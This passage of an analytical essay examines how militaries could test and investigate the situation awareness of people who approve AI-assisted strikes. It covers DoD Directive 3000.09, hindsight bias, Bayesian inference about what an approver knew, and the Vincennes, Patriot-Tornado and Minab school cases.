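Current practice is far from this, according to Green and her co-authors at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the Pentagon. Before fielding most systems, the American military runs a final operational test in which typical users operate the system under realistic conditions. This test is the last chance to find problems with operators' awareness before the system is widely used. "Situational awareness" is a common requirement in these tests, but testers have no standard way to measure it, and in 2023 Green and her co-authors judged testers' practices "inconsistent and rarely objective".

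Testers don't agree on what situation awareness is, so one test may measure whether operators felt informed and another whether they could find a target. Situation awareness is also hard to measure in a realistic mock battle, because the best methods require pausing the battle, or at least having an accurate record of the true situation soon afterwards. A general questionnaire takes little effort and doesn't interrupt anyone, whereas questions tailored to one system take time that the test schedule may not include.

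Their advice depends on what the system is for. If it is meant to improve awareness, as most command-and-control systems are, the requirement should state which of Endsley's levels will improve and how, and testers should use objective measures. If the system has another purpose but may affect awareness, it may be enough to require that awareness doesn't get worse and to check this with established subjective measures.

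That distinction makes sense for a new radio, but it could create a loophole for an approver's console. A contractor might describe the console as a way to process targets faster, which would make awareness a side effect, and testers might then accept a questionnaire. But approvers who have overlooked a clinic will tend to report that they understood the situation. When a person's consent is supposed to be the safeguard, the military should treat their awareness as part of the system's purpose, however the contractor describes the system.

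The Pentagon's newer buying methods put more weight on results. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter about the project: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". Exercises are a good time to ask approvers what they know. But if the mean correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance is roughly right, a console can win on performance while its approvers know very little, particularly if the judges count targets hit.

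### What the Pentagon's directive asks for

The main American policy on weapons with autonomous functions is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). A replacement may be close. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. There was no sign of a published update by mid-November, so the 2023 text is the one to use.

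The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers to make the interface easy for trained operators to understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must train operators and commanders to understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Developers must test the system realistically, against adversaries who adapt, and retest it after significant changes. People who authorise the use of these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, as Garamone (2023) reported for the department in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

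These are reasonable demands, and an approver whose console met all of them would be better off than many. But they concern whether people understand the system, and an approver might know exactly how the labelling software works, and when it fails, without knowing that the building in this picture is a clinic. The directive doesn't require anyone to measure what operators know at the moment of decision, or set a figure for how often they must know it.

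It also does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the environment. But the US delegation to the UN expert group has said that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes "would be exercising little, if any, judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, 2020).

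A tester could apply that statement by staging proposals with obviously false labels. If approvers consent to these as readily as to correctly labelled ones, they are pressing the button reflexively in the sense the delegation described. However, the delegation added that judgement can also be exercised through automation, so the department might answer that the judgement lay in the design of the system. That answer would make it harder to hold the approver responsible for the consent.

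It is also unclear how much of this applies to the truck console. Just Security notes that AI which proposes courses of action to commanders doesn't fit clearly into the directive's categories, and CSIS argues that treating the whole chain of steps leading to a strike as a weapon system would require a new definition. A military could therefore test the missile thoroughly and the software that picked its target hardly at all. The approver's role may also change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised targeting doctrine that envisages AI initiating actions while humans monitor them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If approvers did become monitors, their old test scores would be weak evidence of how well they could do the new job, since noticing a clinic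 before consenting to a strike is a different task from noticing it in time to stop one.

### Whether a poor result makes the institution answerable

Suppose only 36 of the 60 approvers tested know that the building is a clinic, and the military fields the console anyway. If the console produces a thousand proposals a month and one in fifty is beside a protected building, approvers will face twenty such decisions a month and make about eight of them without knowing the building is protected. The chance that this never happens in a given month is about one in 27,000. Nobody can predict which approver or building will be involved, but whoever signed the fielding decision after reading the test report could foresee that some approver would make such a decision unknowingly.

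The main argument for holding the institution answerable relies on test scores for groups, which are much steadier than scores for individuals. The institution also controls the things that would improve those scores, such as the map layer, the training and the number of proposals per hour, whereas the approver controls almost none of them. In the terms of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, people who read the test report are in a position to understand what the system will do. An institution that declined to test to avoid having such a report would be in much the same position as the approver who hid the image-age field.

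The opposing argument is that holding back a new console can also do harm. If only 20 of 60 approvers noticed the clinic with the old console, holding back the new one would leave more clinics at risk. Delay can also get the military's own people killed. Hegseth's memo of 28 September on counter-drone weapons, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes it, tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and allows interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. (Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.) But the memo also says that delivering a system is no success unless operators have the right training and can use it lawfully and safely.

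A poor score may also reflect a flaw in the test. Checking the map layer may be the analyst's job, in which case the approvers were right to leave it alone. The commander in the field may also never have seen the report, which stayed in a distant test office. The law is unsettled too. Just Security discusses a commander who approves a drone swarm strike on a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive, and finds it unclear whether command responsibility would apply to that commander if the drones then broke the law. A commander who only accepted a console with a bad test score is further removed from the strike.

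Officials may commission easier tests if a bad score exposes them to blame. But if the institution takes all the blame, an approver who saw the red outline on the map and ignored it could use the 24 colleagues who never looked as an excuse.

Most of these arguments are about blame, not answerability. "The old console was worse", "the analyst had that job" and "we limited it to areas without clinics" are explanations, some of which may be good, but the institution still has to give them. So a poor group result, known to the people who fielded the console, seems enough to make the institution answerable for fielding it. Whether it is also to blame depends on how good its reasons were and whether it did anything about the problem. A commander is answerable in the same way if they knew of the result or had a duty to ask for it. None of this settles the approver's own case, because 36 of the 60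 people did notice, and an approver who had the time and training to notice still has something to explain.

Haste weakens the institution's explanation. In a June letter, US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether the 90-day deadline for rewriting the directive left enough time to analyze the risks to American troops, and warned of "hastily fielded systems". He was mainly concerned about friendly fire, but a military that skips this analysis for its own soldiers is unlikely to have analyzed the risks to a clinic.

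Tests before deployment don't help much if outsiders can't see the results. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to concerns that included accountability. Later that year, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons under the directive's review process. There is good reason to keep some results secret, since an enemy could use knowledge of which buildings an approver tends to overlook, but a congressional committee could read them in confidence.

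A defence bill now before Congress would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but it doesn't spell out what human judgement would look like. The House passed its version in July 2026, and the Senate has not taken up its own. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that committee staff are negotiating a compromise, which will lapse if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027. The testing provisions that NOTUS describes are for fully autonomous weapons, so they might not cover a console where a person has to give approval.

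## What can be established after an incident

An approver consents to the strike on the truck at 14:07, and the blast kills patients in the clinic. The investigator finds that, at 90 per cent of the freezes in testing, the approver knew whether a building was protected. But the consent is itself evidence that the approver did not know about the clinic, because people who know that a building is a clinic seldom consent to a strike beside it. The investigator therefore cannot assume a 90 per cent chance that the approver knew this time.

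### How a wrong approval changes the odds

Suppose the approver wrongly consents 2 per cent of the time when they know about a clinic and 40 per cent of the time when they don't. In 1,000 proposals for strikes beside clinics, they will know about the clinic in 900 and wrongly consent to 18 of those. In the other 100 they won't know, and will wrongly consent to 40. They knew about the clinic in 18 of the 58 wrong approvals, or 31 per cent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same result:

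P(knew | wrong approval) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.018 / 0.058 ≈ 0.31

A prosecutor with only this figure is far from proving that the approver knew, but there is still nearly one chance in three that they did. Even if they did, the figure doesn't show why they consented. The 18 cases could include slips of the finger, honest misjudgements about how much the truck mattered, and indifference to the patients.

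The result is also very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Knows at test freezes | Wrongly consents when they know | Wrongly consents when they don't | Chance that they knew, after a wrong approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 2 per cent | 40 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 2 per cent | 40 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 5 per cent | 40 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 2 per cent | 10 per cent | 64 per cent |
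| 90 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 40 per cent | 10 per cent |

A military is unlikely to know the two rates of wrong consent for any one person. If someone consents despite knowing in 2 per cent of staged clinics, a tester would need hundreds of sessions to estimate that rate. The test score is uncertain too. If the 90 per cent comes from only ten answers, the chance that the approver knew at 14:07 could be anywhere from 6 to 95 per cent.

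Evidence from the day of the incident can refine this estimate. Suppose exercises show that the map layer is off in 5 per cent of cases where approvers know about a clinic because they were told, and in 40 per cent of cases where they don't know. If the log shows the layer was off at 14:07, the chance that this approver knew falls from 31 per cent to 5. If the layer was on, the chance rises only to 42 per cent. Both figures describe approvers in general who behaved like this one, and a court could reasonably want more specific evidence about this approver before convicting.

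### Memory after the outcome is known

A log can show what was on the approver's screen, but an investigator usually has to ask the approver how they understood it. By then, everyone knows that patients died.

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, then asked them all how likely each possible ending had been. People who had heard an ending thought it much more likely than people who had not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked students to estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall those estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. Psychologists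 call both effects hindsight bias.

An approver who thought at 14:07 that there was a 10 per cent chance of a clinic might therefore sincerely remember thinking 40 per cent. If the charge is recklessness, this mistake would count against them. Fear of punishment encourages them to understate the risk they saw instead, and an investigator who hears "I had no idea" or "I had a bad feeling about it" can't easily tell whether faulty memory or fear has shaped the answer.

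Hindsight can also bias the people who judge the approver. In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for flood precautions. They told another group that the city had not paid for them and that a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. Three-quarters of the first group thought the precautions weren't worth taking, but a majority of the second group thought the city should have taken them. Warning people about hindsight made little difference.

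Two steps could reduce both problems. An approver could dictate a short account of what they believe about the target right after consenting, before anyone sees the damage. Investigators could also send expert reviewers the case mixed with other approvals, some of which ended well, without revealing the outcomes. Neither step takes much effort, though the first would add work to a shift that may have forty proposals waiting.

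### Interviews about the decision

Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s, largely by interviewing fire commanders about difficult fires. The person first describes the incident without interruption. The interviewer then helps them build a timeline and mark the points where they made a decision or could have made a different one. For each point, the interviewer asks what the person saw and heard, what they were trying to achieve, what else they considered and whether the situation reminded them of an earlier one. The interview ends with hypothetical questions, such as what a less experienced person might have done.

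In the truck case, the interviewer might ask, "You opened the first report at 14:05. What were you looking for?" This is better than asking whether the approver knew that both reports rested on one call, because that question reveals what mattered. The interviewer should hear the approver's own account before showing them the log, because the approver may otherwise use the log to fill gaps in their memory.

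The method is better suited to studying expertise than to providing proof. In the Brunel experiment, interviews of this kind did not significantly predict how well the students did. Those students had nothing to lose by being frank, whereas an approver might lose their career or freedom.

Devitt proposes adding questions about responsibility, which she divides into decision responsibility, agency and autonomy, and decision capability. For example, an interviewer would ask when the person felt free to apply their own considerations, when they did not, and what made the difference. She recommends using these questions together with measures of situation awareness. An approver might say, "I stopped feeling that it was my decision once the queue passed thirty," which queries about trucks or buildings would not reveal.

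Devitt intends researchers to use these questions mainly before a system enters service, to find out where operators will feel responsible and perhaps to predict how a later inquiry will judge them. Using them after a strike is a different task, and she offers them as a proposal that needs more research. Operators' feelings of responsibility can also differ from their actual responsibility. An approver who felt nothing because "the software had already decided" may be at fault for that attitude, and a conscientious approver may feel guilty about a strike on a clinic that was missing from every map.

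### Other approvers at the same screens

An investigator can't go back and freeze the console at 14:07, but could re-enact the decision with other qualified approvers who haven't heard about the strike. They would sit at a console that replays the log, with the same queue and the same messages from the analyst. The tester would stop the replay just before the moment of consent, ask the six queries, then let it continue and see who consents. Because these approvers don't know the outcome, hindsight can't affect their answers. Accident investigators have long used a similar thought experiment, the substitution test, in which they ask whether a similarly qualified person would have done the same thing, and a re-enactment would provide data to help answer that question.

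If only three of twenty approvers (15 per cent) know that the building is a clinic, the true share for people like them probably lies between about 3 and 38 per cent. Because the 15 per cent comes from the scene in question, an investigator can use it in the earlier calculation in place of the 90 per cent from ordinary tests. The chance that the original approver knew about the clinic when they wrongly consented then falls from 31 per cent to about 1 per cent, and even with 38 per cent it is only 3 per cent. If seventeen of the twenty know about the clinic, the original approver could probably have known too and may have been careless, but the result doesn't show that they knew.

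The re-enactment has to include everything that affected the approver. Someone may have phoned at 14:04, or the approver may have come to the console after ten hours of work. The military also needs to keep a copy of the software as it was during the incident, because the vendor's fix will change what people see. Participants will know they are being tested and may look more carefully than usual, so the tester should hide the clinic scene among routine proposals.

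Investigators have tried only parts of this in the three cases below. In each case, the person who consented or fired relied on information that turned out to be wrong.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Captain Will Rogers, the engagement approver, gave the order to fire, relying on what his crew told him about the plane.

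According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the Vincennes' computers recorded the signals they processed on magnetic tape, so investigators could compare the crew's reports with the data. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviews several discrepancies between the two. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* describes the crew's mistake about the aircraft's speed.

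| | What the crew reported or believed | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity signal | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used | The Airbus was sending only the kind of code that airliners use |
| Altitude | Falling, from about 11,000 feet | Rising, and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired |
| Speed | That of a fighter | That of an airliner |
| Position | Suspiciously far from the centre of the air corridor | Three or four miles off centre, in a corridor 20 miles wide |

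The wrong code may have come from another aircraft, because the operator had aimed his equipment at the airfield and had to move the aim by hand to follow the plane. Nobody has explained the altitude error as convincingly. A crew member reported that the plane was descending 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. Three others backed him up, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently, and he called it the most puzzling mistake. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, an unofficial account, says the computer had given the Airbus a new track number and its old one to an American jet that really was descending. If so, the crew member read the American jet's altitude. Anonymous officials said that two nearby frigates had reported the plane as level or climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*.

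Investigators established fairly well what Rogers had heard. His crew had told him that the plane was an F-14. It had not answered repeated warnings, and at the last moment he heard that it was descending. He testified that the altitude was one piece of information among many. It is less clear how seriously he considered that the plane might be commercial, as one officer had suggested. Nobody else in the control room disputed that it was a fighter.

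Testers could have checked for this kind of failure beforehand by freezing an exercise with the same geometry and asking each of the four crew members separately whether the plane was climbing and which track number they were reading. All four reading the wrong track would be a different problem from one misreading it and the other three repeating what he said. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, the congressional auditors had complained that tests of the ship's combat system lacked the stress training that might have prepared operators for such a situation.

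Crowe judged that the wrong altitude probably hadn't changed the outcome, because the plane was still a possible threat and there was almost no time left. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* notes that Rogers's superior had already given him permission to fire when the altitude report came. But Crowe's judgement is a claim about what a captain would have done, and the Navy could have tested it by replaying the tapes to forty captains, telling half that the plane was climbing and half that it was descending, and counting how many in each group fired. Crowe and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, did watch a partial reconstruction on a mock-up of the ship's system, but they already knew the outcome and used the visit to judge the displays. Crowe thought afterwards that the captain needed crucial data separated from the rest and that a large display should perhaps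 show whether a plane was ascending or descending.

Before Crowe's review came out, leaks from the investigation had blamed the crew, not the machines, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. Crowe concluded that no one on the ship had acted culpably, since the captain had acted reasonably given "what was in his mind at the time". He held Iran principally responsible. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. Crowe's standard is close to the subjective one that several legal tests use, and his reading of it may be right. But he was a senior officer of the service that had fired, and no one outside it checked his judgement about what other captains would have done.

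### An RAF Tornado, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* states that the battery had identified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about 60 seconds to decide, according to a press report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

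Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the RAF's board of inquiry had found no single cause. The Patriot crew had followed their rules for self-defence, and the Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) adds that the airmen thought the transponder was working normally and that communications problems had left the battery operating on its own. The board also criticised the Patriot system's criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement and the training. Its summary, reposted on an aviation forum as *Gulf Tornado BOI Published*, says that Patriot crews learn to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Had this crew waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane.

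The crew believed that a missile was coming at them because the system had classified the incoming object as one. The public findings are mostly about how the system and the procedures misled the crew, and much less about what each person was thinking. The British Ministry of Defence published a document that its *Military aircraft accident summary* page describes as written for "the non specialist". Even the board had trouble obtaining American technical data in a usable format, which the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* lists among the reasons the inquiry took a year.

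If someone had frozen the Patriot crew's screens and asked what the object was, the crew would have answered "an anti-radiation missile". That answer would have been wrong, and it would have shown little about the crew because it only repeated the console's label. A better question would have been "What would make this label wrong?", since an operator who couldn't answer it had not learned when the system fails. Another would have been "Which friendly aircraft are due back tonight?", though an operator who couldn't answer that may only have lacked a working link to headquarters. A test before the war, with a staged friendly aircraft whose transponder was dead, would have shown how many crews fired. If most of them had, the army would have known before the two men's deaths that the rules were dangerous.

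The 2004 news release *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* reported US Central Command's finding that the crew had followed their procedures and had not been negligent. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder, which was British. The two inquiries agreed on what the crew did but placed the cause in different parts of the system. Neither held an individual responsible. That seems fair to the crew if they did what their training told them to do, but the people who wrote the training and the classification criteria still had something to explain.

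### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In March the Pentagon opened a command investigation under a general from outside Central Command, which had carried out the attack (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of what investigators found, citing unnamed officials.

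The officials describe a series of missed opportunities. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images show that walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017, but the military's database still classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The order to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first day left little time for checks. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut most of those teams, and planners had decided not to involve them. According to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), Central Command had built the target coordinates on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

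No public account identifies the person who approved the strike or what that person had read. Since the database was wrong, the approver may well have believed that the building was military. The approver might, for example, have asked how old the information was and received a false answer, seen an old date and gone ahead, or never considered its age. Only the last two would suggest negligence or recklessness, and nothing published distinguishes these possibilities.

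Much less is known about the part that AI played than the headlines suggest. The military fed the site into the Maven Smart System, the software that helps it manage targets, and the site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials say that some personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Several things remain unknown:

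- whether Maven's AI ranked the school as a target or only displayed a choice that people had made
- whether the screen showed the age of the intelligence
- whether the approver was among those who expected the software to catch errors
- whether people working without Maven, but just as fast, would have caught the mistake

The error was in the database before Maven received it, so the strike could have gone wrong without AI. AI could still have contributed, because Maven cut some preparation from hours to minutes, and people had less occasion to ask about the site. "Over-reliance on AI" could mean this loss of time, a mistaken belief about what the software checks, or uncritical acceptance of its recommendations. Different people would have to answer for each of these failures.

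Probes could have separated them. Before the war, testers could have put former military sites into an exercise and asked approvers "When did anyone last confirm that this is still military?" and "Would the software warn you if nobody had?" A wrong answer to the second question would have revealed the mistaken expectation about Maven in time to correct it. Many people handled the target over several days, so testers would have had to question people at each stage, not only at consent. Re-enactment is still possible, but investigators would need the February version of the software. Palantir has since added functions that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence, and approvers who used them might catch the error and make the original approver look careless.

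Investigators interviewed service members who took part, who by then knew about the children, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold the investigation's report until after the elections at the earliest, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. On 22 November, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), on the Russian site 72news.ru, summarised an article in The Atlantic and noted that the government had still not given the causes of the strike. The House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within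 30 days of completing it, but this may not help much while the Pentagon says the report isn't complete.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and no one is publicly known to have faced discipline. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". This finding concerns a state, and a court would need much more to convict a person. In late November a court in Tehran heard a claim for damages by victims' families. Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US* reported that the American side did not appear and that the court had not reached a verdict. Iranian state media also claim that Iran has started proceedings in the United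 States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Disciplining individuals would not necessarily reveal what they knew. Devitt recalls the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that killed forty-two people. The military punished twelve of the sixteen personnel involved, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command. Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible but never got an answer.

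### Whether "loss of situation awareness" explains anything

The safety scientist Sidney Dekker objects to the phrase "lost situation awareness", which a summary of these cases might apply to the crew of the Vincennes. He argues that investigators know after an accident which facts mattered, compare those facts with what the operator noticed, and call the difference a loss of awareness. But the operator was aware of many things, and only the outcome shows that they were the wrong ones. The phrase sounds like a measurement, but using it faults operators for not knowing what became clear only later.

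Dekker and Erik Hollnagel had argued in 2004 that terms such as "complacency" and "situation awareness" relabel a failure without explaining it. John Flach, another human factors researcher, had warned in 1995 that the reasoning can be circular, with investigators inferring from a bad decision that the operator had lost awareness and then citing the loss of awareness to explain the decision. Dekker wants investigators to ask why the operator's actions made sense at the time, given what the operator saw, was trying to do and had learned to expect.

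Endsley answered critics of the concept, including Dekker, in a 2015 article on misconceptions about situation awareness. She argued that a finding of poor awareness is a starting point for inquiry, not a way of blaming the operator, and that the cause usually lies in the system's design, the workload or the training. She also argued that the concept doesn't depend on hindsight, because before anything goes wrong analysts work out what operators need to know, and testers score operators' answers while the outcome is still undecided. Awareness is also distinct from success, in her view, since an operator can have one without the other.

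Endsley is right that situation awareness can be measured independently of the outcome. If freezing the screens and questioning an approver shows that they took the clinic for a warehouse at 14:07, that finding holds whatever happens at 14:09. But nobody froze the screens on the Vincennes or questioned the Patriot crew before they fired. Investigators who write "loss of situation awareness" about such cases have usually inferred it from the result, which is the practice Dekker objects to. Endsley's point about design describes well how researchers use the concept, and Crowe's recommendations about the displays fit it, but prosecutors and newspapers don't have to use the concept that way.

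Part of her defence can still hold after an incident, though. If a military listed the status of neighbouring buildings before any strike as something an approver must know, an investigator who asks about the clinic is not choosing the question in hindsight. If the investigator adds neighbouring buildings to the list only after the clinic is hit, Dekker's objection fully applies. A military that wants to use the concept fairly should therefore date its list of critical facts and keep the old versions.

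Dekker's approach has its own difficulty, because almost everything people do makes sense to them at the time, including hiding the image-age field to tidy up the screen. An investigator who only reconstructs the approver's point of view may never ask whether the approver should have seen things differently. Dekker still wants people to account for what they do, but he has argued that they should be able to tell their side of an accident without expecting punishment, so that others can learn from it. That fits answerability better than it fits blame. It is harder to ask the families of the dead to accept it, since they may want both answerability and blame.

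The two sides could probably agree on a report of the truck strike in which the investigator wrote that the map layer was off by default, that immediately after consenting the approver said the building was a warehouse, and that seventeen of twenty other approvers at the same screens thought so too. Neither side would be satisfied with "the approver lost situation awareness."
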